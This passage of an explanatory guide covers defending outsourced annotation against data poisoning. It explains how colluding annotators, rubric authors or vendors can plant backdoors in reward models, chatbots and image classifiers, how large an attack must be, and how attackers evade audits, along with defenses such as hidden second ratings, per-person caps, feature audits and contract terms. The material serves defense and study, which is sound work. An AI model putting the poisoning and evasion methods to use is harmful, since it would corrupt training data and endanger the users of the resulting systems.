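(The ordinary prompts are for the attack with angry remarks.) Both attacks carried over from the reward model to the finished chatbot with only 1% of pairs changed. This doesn't directly contradict Rando and Tramèr, because Dutta and colleagues attacked a narrower target, violent requests only, and used different models and a different measure of harm. The models gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of ordinary prompts, so the effect of the trigger is the difference between the columns, about 35 percentage points in the third row.

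At a poisoning rate of 1%, one prolific annotator could plant this backdoor alone. An annotator who supplied 4% of the data, the average among Anthropic's main crowdworkers, would need to use only a quarter of their prompts for the attack.

Other attackers can add whole new pairs, including the text of the responses, which takes more access than most annotators have. In one test in *Best-of-Venom* (2024), such pairs made up 4.6% of the collection. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of attack mathematically. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the result, the attacker has to add pairs in proportion to the size of the original collection. A larger collection therefore helps against someone who can write only a limited number of pairs.

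### Why nobody outvotes a rubric

A preference rating affects training through one pair of responses, while a rubric applies to every answer the chatbot gives to a question. A general rubric may cover thousands of questions. An automatic checker also applies to every answer, either comparing it with a stored solution or running the chatbot's code through tests, so the people who wrote the solution or tests have in effect labeled every answer in advance.

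In a typical setup, the chatbot writes eight answers to each question and goes through the set of questions five times, so each stored solution is used to grade 40 answers. A criterion that applies to 1,000 questions affects 40,000 grades. Hiring more graders does not correct a bad criterion, because they all follow the same rubric.

A criterion can matter far more than its share of the marks suggests. One common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

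advantage = (grade − average grade) / standard deviation of the grades

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which was written by a dishonest author to favor a particular brand. All eight answers meet the nine honest criteria, but only two meet the dishonest one. Those two get a grade of 1.0 and the other six get 0.9. The average is 0.925 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the two answers are 1.73 standard deviations above the average, which is their advantage. It would be the same if the dishonest criterion were the entire rubric. The honest criteria offer protection only when some answers meet more of them than others do.

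In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed that training with automatic checkers can plant a backdoor even when the checker works correctly. They added 200 items to collections of 8,000 to 13,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each item combined a normal question with a harmful request and a trigger. The chatbot could earn the reward for a correct answer only if it also complied with the harmful request, and it earned nothing if it refused.

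After this training, five language models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 76% of harmful requests with the trigger, depending on the model and subject. When the same models trained on the clean collections, the range was 11% to 26%. Performance on the subjects hardly changed. For example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 38.1% in mathematics with the added items and 37.9% without them.

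In this study, the attacker controls both the questions and the labels in part of the training data. An annotator who only grades finished answers could not carry out this attack. But some contractors, like those in the Verge feature, write questions, ideal answers and rubrics for the same project, which gives them the access it requires. The attackers never altered the checker, so the experiment is not direct evidence about dishonest rubrics. A rubric author could influence the chatbot more simply, by writing a criterion that rewards the wrong behavior.

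### Getting second ratings on a hidden sample

A buyer who collects one rating per pair can pay for a second rating on some pairs. The second annotator should not see the first choice, and neither annotator should know which pairs get two ratings. Honest people often disagree, so it matters a great deal which pairs the buyer selects for a second rating.

Suppose 100 annotators rate 100,000 pairs, spread evenly over ten topics. Each person rates 1,000 pairs, 100 on each topic. An attack that reverses 1% of all ratings, all on one topic, reverses 1,000 of that topic's 10,000 ratings, or 10%, the same share as the 500 mislabeled trucks. Twenty colluding annotators could do this by reversing half of their ratings on the topic.

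The buyer can afford 10,000 second ratings. If they all go to the topic that matters most, such as requests for dangerous information, they cover all 100 of each annotator's pairs on that topic. Spread over the whole job, they would cover only about ten of each annotator's 100, too few to tell attackers from honest people. Over the 100 pairs, an honest annotator will disagree with an honest second annotator on about 27, and an attacker who reverses half of the ratings will disagree on about 50. A threshold of 46 disagreements, strict enough for 1,000 tests, would catch each attacker about 80% of the time.

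The second annotators should come from another vendor or the buyer's own staff, so they are unlikely to belong to the same coalition. An annotator who crosses the threshold may still be disagreeing honestly, so the buyer should read the disputed pairs before removing anyone.

### Comparing annotators by topic and phrase

Besides sorting ratings by topic, the buyer can compare how each annotator rates prompts that contain a certain phrase, and which kinds of response the annotator favors when others disagree. Useful response features include length, refusals, brand names and unusual punctuation. In another test by Wang and colleagues, reversing 5% of the ratings in favor of responses with more exclamation marks raised the share of answers containing one from 1.7% to 76.3%. An annotator who did this would stand out in a comparison based on punctuation, but not in an overall agreement score.

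Searching for repeated phrases works well against a fixed secret word, which has to appear in hundreds of prompts. It would probably miss the angry remarks, because Dutta and colleagues used each one only two to four times. A buyer could have a language model sort the prompts by meaning and tone, then compare annotators within each group. Dutta and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to look for suspicious examples. It found more of them, with fewer false alarms, when it was given more information about the kind of trigger. A real buyer would not have that information, so it makes sense to try several ways of sorting.

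The buyer can also divide the annotators into two groups, train a small reward model on each group's ratings and look for the prompts on which the two models disagree most. If all members of a coalition are in one group, their backdoor will affect only that group's model. Accounts that share a payment destination should therefore go in the same group.

Automatic filters are less dependable. After Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs that fit the reward model worst, the chatbot still wrote longer answers to 65% of prompts, down from 73%, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. None of the three defenses that Wu and colleagues tried on their language model had much effect, even when only 0.3% of ratings were reversed. Against the angry remarks, the best of six defenses reduced harmful answers from 76% to 53%. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip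 Attacks* (2026) proposes a change to DPO meant to withstand a limited number of reversed ratings, including ones that an attacker has chosen.

Methods for finding influential ratings may be more useful for choosing which ratings people should inspect than for discarding ratings automatically. Shi and colleagues improved their reward model's safety by discarding the ratings that did least to support it. A buyer could instead send such ratings to a second annotator, so that sincere opinions aren't discarded without review.

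### Limiting each person's share and separating roles

Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators, each with a small part of the work. They note that only 70 people rated the collection of 330,000 pairs, so four of them could have controlled nearly 6%. In the example with 100 annotators and a cap of 1% per person, at least ten people would have to cooperate to reverse 1% of all ratings on one topic, each reversing every rating they give there. Their choices would then differ from a second annotator's about 73% of the time, which is easy to detect. An attack that needs only 0.3% would still take at least three people.

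The cap offers much less protection if annotators write their own prompts. Someone who supplies 1% of the data can put a trigger in every prompt and reverse every rating, which could be enough for the attack with angry remarks. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rate the responses. If the platform assigns the second person at random, a coalition that makes up 10% of both groups will rate only a tenth of its own prompts, or 1% of the collection. Honest annotators will rate the rest, and the chatbot will learn from their ratings to respond safely when the trigger is present.

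### Reviewing rubrics before training

The person who writes a rubric should not be the only one who approves it. A reviewer who works for the buyer can check each criterion against the purpose of the task, and a second expert can grade a few answers without seeing the rubric. If answers that the expert rejects score high on the rubric, the buyer should find out which criterion raised their scores.

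A buyer can also test a rubric on answers of known quality, including some that are well written but wrong or unsafe. Because GRPO magnifies small differences in score, the test should include groups of similar answers that differ on only one or two criteria. Regrading the answers with one criterion removed at a time shows which criterion decides their ranking. Automatic checkers need similar tests, using wrong answers that should fail and correct answers in an unusual format that should pass.

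These tests would not catch the attack by Guo and colleagues, because the problem was in the questions, but reading the questions would. If 200 of about 8,200 items are malicious, a random sample of 150 has a 98% chance of containing at least one, and a mathematics question that also asks for help with something harmful is easy to recognise. The buyer should draw this sample from the final training file, since someone could add items after the review. The buyer should also keep a record of who wrote or changed each question, solution and criterion.

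## Checking a vendor's labels from outside the vendor

Vendors often run redundancy, gold-question and agreement checks on their own platforms and report the results themselves. This arrangement fails if the attacker is the vendor or someone senior there. The vendor, like the engineer who exports the file, can change labels after its annotators have passed every check, so its reports can all be true even though some of the delivered labels are false.

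Buyers often look for a vendor with good internal checks. *AIMS.au* (2025), which presents a dataset of companies' statements on modern slavery, describes a shortlist of two annotation companies and calls a solid quality assurance process essential. The annotators had passed background checks and interviews, and the process included random checks of finished work and repeated tests on unseen documents. Such measures help against careless annotators, but a company that runs its own checks can get around them.

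| Check | How a dishonest vendor can pass it | What the buyer should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Change the label after the vote, or invent matching answers | Individual answers, sent to the buyer as annotators submit them |
| Gold questions | Give annotators the answers, or report false scores | Questions that the vendor cannot recognise, with their answers |
| Agreement scores | Calculate them before changing the labels | The data needed to recalculate them |
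| Accuracy of the trained model | Put the same errors in the training and test labels | Test labels from another source |

A vendor that runs the platform can invent individual answers, so the buyer also needs some labels from people the vendor does not control.

### Having another party relabel a hidden sample

Suppose one vendor labels half of the 50,000 photographs. Its 25,000 include 2,500 trucks, and it labels 20% of the trucks "deer", which gives the 500 wrong labels in the running example. The buyer picks a random 10% of the vendor's photographs and has another party label them without seeing the vendor's labels.

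This sample contains about 250 trucks, and the vendor will have labeled about 50 of them "deer". Even if honest annotators mislabeled 3% of trucks as "deer", which is a high rate for two such different classes, the buyer would expect only 7 or 8. The buyer can then open the 50 photographs and check the labels.

The binomial test from the section on gold questions gives the required sample size. With 90 class pairs to test, the thresholds below keep the chance of any false alarm about an honest vendor under 5%.

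| Share relabeled | Photographs | Trucks compared | Planted "deer" labels among them | Threshold | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 25 | 5 | 6 | 38% |
| 2% | 500 | 50 | 10 | 8 | 81% |
| 5% | 1,250 | 125 | 25 | 12 | Over 99% |
| 10% | 2,500 | 250 | 50 | 19 | Over 99.9% |

A 5% sample is enough here, but the number of items in each class matters more than the percentage. *PhoneValue-Bench* (2026), a dataset for inspecting used phones, has second labels for about 10% of its orders, which is only 85 orders. If there were ten equal classes, each would have eight or nine. Kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, depending on what the annotators were judging. A single team of eight people labeled the orders, so these scores are evidence of consistency within the team and would not reveal a plan that the whole team shared.

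For photographs, an employee of the buyer can first do a quicker check by looking at a random sample from each class. The vendor's file contains about 3,000 photographs labeled "deer", of which 500 show trucks. A random sample of 60 "deer" photographs would include about ten trucks, and sampling all ten classes this way would take only 600 photographs. The check works less well when the right label is a matter of judgment, because someone who sees the vendor's label first may accept it.

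An AI model can also check the label on every item. For *IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026), a dataset about industrial products, AI models produced 240,054 candidate annotations. An independent model then reviewed all of them and dropped 23.9%, and experts checked a random 10% of the products. In the running example, a model's review of all 25,000 photographs would include all 500 mislabeled trucks. The buyer should choose a model that the vendor's annotators do not use, since otherwise both sets of labels could contain the same mistakes.

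None of these samples would reliably catch the smallest attack by Xu and colleagues. If the vendor placed all 45 wrong labels in its half, a 10% sample would contain four or five of them, spread over nine true classes.

### When the vendor knows the sample or shares a subcontractor

If the vendor learns which photographs the other party will relabel, it can label those honestly and place its 500 wrong labels among the other 2,250 trucks. The comparison would not reveal the wrong labels, and the attack would be almost as easy as before, because the vendor would have to mislabel 22% of those trucks instead of 20% of all the trucks.

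A vendor could learn this from a separate batch, unusual file names or a contact at the other firm. The simplest protection is to choose the sample after the vendor delivers its labels. The buyer keeps an untouched copy of the delivery, draws the photographs at random, gives them new file names and mixes them with other work. The vendor should not be able to replace the delivered labels until the comparison is finished.

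Sampling after delivery can fail if both firms send work to the same subcontractor. Suppose the subcontractor planted the false labels and can recognise the photographs when they come back. If it does all of the second firm's work, it can call the same trucks "deer" again, and the two sets of labels will agree. If it does half of the work, about 25 of the 50 false labels will still show up as disagreements. If it does 80%, only about 10 will, which is close to the 7 or 8 that honest mistakes might produce.

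The same problem can arise without a formal subcontract, because one person can buy annotator accounts at both firms and work under different names. The buyer should therefore have its own staff label part of the sample. A random 500 photographs would include about 50 trucks, enough to catch this attack about 81% of the time. If the staff's labels differ from both firms' labels in the same way, the buyer should suspect that the firms share annotators.

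### Keeping a record of who gave each label

The buyer should ask for a version of the finished file that shows, for each label, the annotator's code, their original answer, the time they gave it, and the code of anyone who later changed it. The codes do not have to reveal names, but each person should keep the same code throughout the job. The vendor can keep the list that connects codes to accounts and payments.

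These records let the buyer calculate an error table for each annotator and remove one person's labels later. They offer less protection against the vendor, which could spread its changes thinly over many annotators' codes, so the buyer should also analyse all of a vendor's labels as a group.

Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, use such records during training. Their method works in three steps:

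1. Divide the training data by contributor.
2. Train one model for each contributor, using only that contributor's labels. The model also learns from everyone else's images, but without their labels.
3. Combine the models' answers whenever someone classifies a new image.

A contributor's false labels can directly affect only one model, and the others can outvote that model. The buyer does not need to know the trigger or which contributor is dishonest.

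The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Each dataset had five contributors, and one, two or three of them were attackers. Every attacker supplied 10% of the data, put a visible trigger on all of their images and gave them all the same false label. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images the models classified correctly.

| Test images | Ordinary training | One model per contributor |
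|---|---|---|
| Clean, one attacker | 87.3 | 93.4 |
| With the trigger, one attacker | 12.3 | 93.4 |
| Clean, three attackers | 84.0 | 92.6 |
| With any of the three triggers | 6.5 to 11.5 | 92.5 to 92.6 |

The triggers had almost no effect on the combined models. The improvement on clean images is less meaningful because the two columns report results from different networks and training methods.

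The three attackers were a majority of the five contributors, but each used a different trigger and target class, so each trigger fooled only one model. If they had cooperated on one trigger, three backdoored models could have outvoted the two honest ones. The method therefore depends on grouping the data correctly. Someone with three accounts could control three models unless the buyer knew the accounts were linked and put them in one group.

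In the running example, the vendor that labels half the photographs would control one model. With only one other vendor, the two models would disagree about trucks with the trigger, and neither would have a majority. If two independent firms each labeled a quarter of the photographs, their models could outvote the dishonest vendor's, but the buyer would have to train three models and run all of them on every new image.

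Dawson and colleagues did not test label-only backdoors. Their method should in principle work against such backdoors, because the false labels never reach the other models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an attack on this kind of training through its unlabeled images in AI 100-2, a guide to attacks on machine learning. Someone who can change only labels cannot carry out that attack.

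NIST also lists defenses that split the training data without using records of who supplied it. A random split into five parts would put about 100 of the 500 wrong labels in each part. Splitting by contributor makes the wrong labels easier to outvote because it keeps them together in the dishonest vendor's part.

The record also lets a buyer cap how much each person supplies. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) propose a way to choose the cap. The buyer poisons a growing share of the training data and finds the smallest share at which the model starts to learn a backdoor. The test uses a trigger that covers 5–10% of each input, which is easier to learn than a realistic trigger, so a real attack should need a larger share of the data.

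Choosing different training settings raised the necessary share three- to fivefold and slightly reduced accuracy. These tests changed inputs as well as labels, so they do not measure resistance to a label-only backdoor. A cap of this kind suits individual annotators better than vendors, because a vendor that labels half a collection would far exceed it.

### Auditing labels with features that never saw them

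A buyer can audit the delivered file without the vendor's help or any labels known to be correct. Dey and Islam tested several such audits against a FLIP attack with 1,500 wrong labels. They scored how suspicious each photograph's label looked, deleted the photographs with the highest scores and trained the classifier on the rest.

The audit relies on features, the numbers that an image model uses to describe a picture. Photographs of similar things have similar features, so a truck labeled "deer" will usually have features closest to those of other trucks. Dey and Islam used a smaller version of DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, which describes each photograph with 384 numbers. The vendor's labels are not used to compute these features, so false labels cannot affect them.

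They used two main kinds of score. The neighbor score is the share of a photograph's 20 nearest neighbors that have a different label. If 18 of the 20 photographs most like a supposed deer carry other labels, its score is 0.9. The class-average score compares each photograph with the average features of every class:

score = similarity to the closest class average − similarity to the average of its assigned class

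If a truck labeled "deer" has a similarity of 0.8 to the truck average and 0.5 to the deer average, it scores 0.3. A photograph closest to the average of its labeled class scores 0, as about 92% did. Because false labels also affect these averages, the best version leaves out the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recalculates the average.

Many earlier methods take features from a model trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam changed only the source of the features, keeping the same labels and neighbor score. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong label looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where guessing would give 50%. When the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, the figure was 54.6% with the backdoored model's features and 96.7% with DINOv2's. The same type of network as the backdoored model reached 99.5% when trained on correct labels,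 so training on the false labels had made the features almost useless for finding them.

The researchers counted the photographs whose labels differed from those of more than half their nearest neighbors. They then deleted the same number of photographs, choosing those with the highest class-average scores. The table compares the results with those of SPECTRE, the defense that Jha and colleagues recommend against FLIP. SPECTRE looks for unusual examples in the features of a model trained on the suspect labels.

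| Attack and defense | Photographs deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer, DINOv2 audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats, DINOv2 audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

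The audit removed the truck backdoor, cutting its success rate to about the 0.1% baseline for correct labels, and restored most of the lost accuracy. The dog backdoor became much weaker but survived, with a success rate of 24.3%, far above its 6.1% baseline. Two other attacks, which targeted cars as trucks and cats as dogs, also still succeeded about 24% of the time.

SPECTRE also stopped the truck attack, but to find 90% of the wrong labels it deleted 8,555 correctly labeled photographs, while the DINOv2 audit deleted 69. On the dog attack, SPECTRE did not find 90% of the wrong labels even after deleting half of every class. When given the attacker's target class, it did about as well as the audit there, but a real buyer would not know that class. SPECTRE also requires training a model on the suspect labels first, so the whole process takes about twice as long as one training run. The DINOv2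 audit adds about 8% to training time.

The audit's results differed between the attacks partly because dogs resemble cats more than trucks resemble deer. Dey and Islam counted how many photographs an attacker could relabel without most of each photograph's nearest neighbors disagreeing with the new label. They found 265 dogs that could be relabeled "cat" and no trucks that could be relabeled "deer". Of the 90 pairs of classes, 29 had no such photographs, but they tested only one of those, so the audit's complete success on trucks may not extend to the others. The count also requires correct labels, so a buyer cannot use it to predict how well the audit will work on a suspect file.

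### Why a better detection score can leave a stronger backdoor

The DINOv2 audit weakened the dog attack more than Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors. After each method deleted 2,728 photographs, the attack still succeeded 25.7% of the time with the audit and 67.3% with Confident Learning. Researchers often judge an audit by how well it ranks wrong labels above correct ones, which would favor Confident Learning here. It ranked the wrong label higher in 95.9% of pairs of one wrong and one correct label, compared with 95.1% for the audit.

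The ranking score covers all 50,000 photographs, most of which are easy to rank, but only the few thousand most suspicious are deleted. Confident Learning found roughly half as many wrong labels near the top of its list. Counting the wrong labels found is not enough either, because on both attacks one version of the neighbor score ranked wrong labels better than the original but left a slightly stronger backdoor.

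A buyer therefore needs to judge an audit by the model trained afterwards. The buyer can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger, but it can plant its own backdoor in a similar collection with trusted labels, run the audit, retrain the model and test the known trigger. This trial should include several pairs of similar classes, because an audit that works on trucks and deer may fail on dogs and cats.

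The audit became much less effective when the attacker knew about it. Dey and Islam let the attacker use the defender's scoring code to choose wrong labels that would look ordinary. On the dog attack, the class-average score found only 1.4% of the wrong labels chosen to avoid it. The neighbor score had done worse against ordinary attacks, but it found 58.5% of these labels. The neighbor score was also harder to avoid, since under the same limit on suspicion the attacker could place only five wrong labels, compared with 579 for the class-average score.

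Auditing with a score the attacker did not expect made little difference to the trained model. Against an attacker who avoided the class-average score, the backdoor worked 24.2% of the time after an audit with that score and 22.2% after an audit with the neighbor score, a gap that could be due to chance. Deleting photographs lowered the attack success rate by only four or five percentage points in these tests.

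However, hiding from the audit had already made the attack much weaker. Even without deletions, it worked less than about 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who ignored the audit. For trucks, even a loose limit on the neighbor score reduced the success rate from 99.9% to 1.7%. An audit can help even if it finds few wrong labels, because the attacker has to give up the wrong labels that help the attack most. A more capable attacker might lose less, since the one in these tests did not redesign the attack around the audit.

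These results cover one dataset, one type of classifier, one trigger and 1,500 wrong labels, three times as many as in the running example. DINOv2 also recognises the kinds of pictures in CIFAR-10 very well, and it may be less useful for medical scans, satellite images or industrial inspections.

The buyer can have a person review the photographs the audit flags and correct the wrong labels, rather than delete them all. In the truck test, this would mean reviewing 2,981 photographs, about 6% of the collection. The review would save correctly labeled photographs and show whether the errors follow a pattern. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, but they suggest correcting labels as a next step.

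### Contract terms that make these checks possible

A buyer can run the DINOv2 audit on any file it receives, but most of the other checks need the vendor's cooperation. A vendor under suspicion has little reason to volunteer records, so the buyer should settle five matters before work starts.

The contract should let the buyer see individual answers, annotator codes, gold-question results and the history of changes. It should also let the buyer send any part of the work to another party without notice, and withhold final acceptance until the two sets of labels have been compared. Payment should not depend only on an agreement score, because the vendor can raise it by editing answers.

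The vendor and the firm that relabels the sample should each name every firm and platform that supplies their annotators, and ask the buyer before adding another. If they refuse to share their lists with the buyer, an independent auditor can compare the lists and report any overlap.

Any change to an answer after submission should leave a record, and large changes should require a second person's approval. Vendor engineers who don't need to edit labels should have read-only access to them.

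A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A digital signature also shows whose key approved that version. If the platform signs each batch of answers as annotators submit it, the buyer can tell whether someone changed labels afterwards. A signature made only at the end is weaker evidence, because the vendor could alter the labels before signing. The vendor should not hold the platform's signing key, since it could then sign altered answers.

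The vendor should keep records linking annotator codes to accounts and payments for as long as the buyer uses the model. If the buyer finds deliberate mislabeling, the vendor should identify linked accounts, help remove their labels and pay for replacements. The contract can also require the vendor to report breaches and suspected sabotage within a fixed time.

### What official guidance asks for

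*AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, gives the most practical advice on records and signatures. It recommends signing the original data and having each person sign any changes they make. This explicitly includes data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which covers preference ratings. It also recommends a record of changes that people can add to but not edit, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. It advises the buyer to verify the database's certificate before each training run, and to stop the run and audit the whole database if that check fails.

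The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring data suppliers to certify formally that their data contains no known compromised data. This gives limited protection here, because a vendor can lie, or can sign honestly without knowing what one of its engineers did. Most of the guidance on outside data is about large collections from the web, where the attacker may control the content as well as the labels. The guidance does not explain how to compare vendors or find shared subcontractors.

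NIST's AI 100-2 lists control over labels among the capabilities an attacker may have. Against targeted poisoning, it suggests limiting access to training data, checking the data, and recording where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. But its definition of a backdoor attack requires the attacker to add the trigger to training examples, which leaves out label-only backdoors. A buyer relying on that definition could wrongly conclude that unaltered photographs rule out a backdoor. The guide's section on poisoning gives no specific advice about outsourced labeling.

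According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. That wording can cover false labels, although the article does not mention labels or vendors. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which fits less well because a vendor's staff have permission to handle the labels. A company that sells a high-risk system would have to use its contracts to get the necessary records from vendors.

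The duty does not apply until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU extended the deadlines for high-risk systems through an amendment published in July 2026.

None of the three documents specifies how many gold questions to use, how much vendors' work should overlap, or how large a share of the labels one annotator may provide. A buyer who follows their advice on signatures and access can still receive a correctly signed file in which 500 trucks are labeled "deer".

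### What to do after finding false labels

The buyer should first stop training on the file and save copies of it, the individual answers and the access records. It should do this before telling the vendor, in case someone there tries to alter the evidence. It should also check whether a reviewer, an engineer or a bad instruction caused the errors before accusing an annotator.

The buyer can then trace the false labels through the record of changes. If they match the annotators' original answers, the investigation should cover those people and any linked accounts. If the false labels appeared later, it should cover whoever could edit or export the file. A buyer who first notices a problem when a deployed model makes strange mistakes may not know which labels to examine. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible.

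Correcting only the errors already found is risky. Suppose the buyer rechecks only the roughly 3,000 photographs that the dishonest vendor labeled "deer". In the FLIP labels that Dey and Islam examined, about a fifth of the wrong labels named some other class, so roughly 100 of 500 wrong labels could remain. That is probably too few for a strong FLIP backdoor, but more than the 45 that Xu and colleagues needed. If the buyer suspects the vendor itself, it should replace all 25,000 of the vendor's labels.

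Removing one annotator's answers requires far fewer new answers when several people labeled each photograph. If the annotator gave 1,500 answers in the three-answer job, removing them leaves two answers on each of those photographs. If the other annotators err 5% of the time, the remaining two will differ on about 150 photographs, and only those need another answer. The buyer should also check the photographs where a linked account supplied one of the remaining answers.

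Correcting the file does not change a model already trained on it. NIST notes that some backdoors survive when a developer retrains only the last few layers on clean data. The safest course is to retrain the model from scratch, or from a copy saved before it was trained on the suspect labels. The buyer should do the same for any other model trained on those labels or built on the affected one.

Before releasing the new model, the buyer should test its accuracy on each class and, if the investigation uncovered the trigger, measure the attack success rate. The vendor's other clients may also need a warning, because the same people may have labeled their data.
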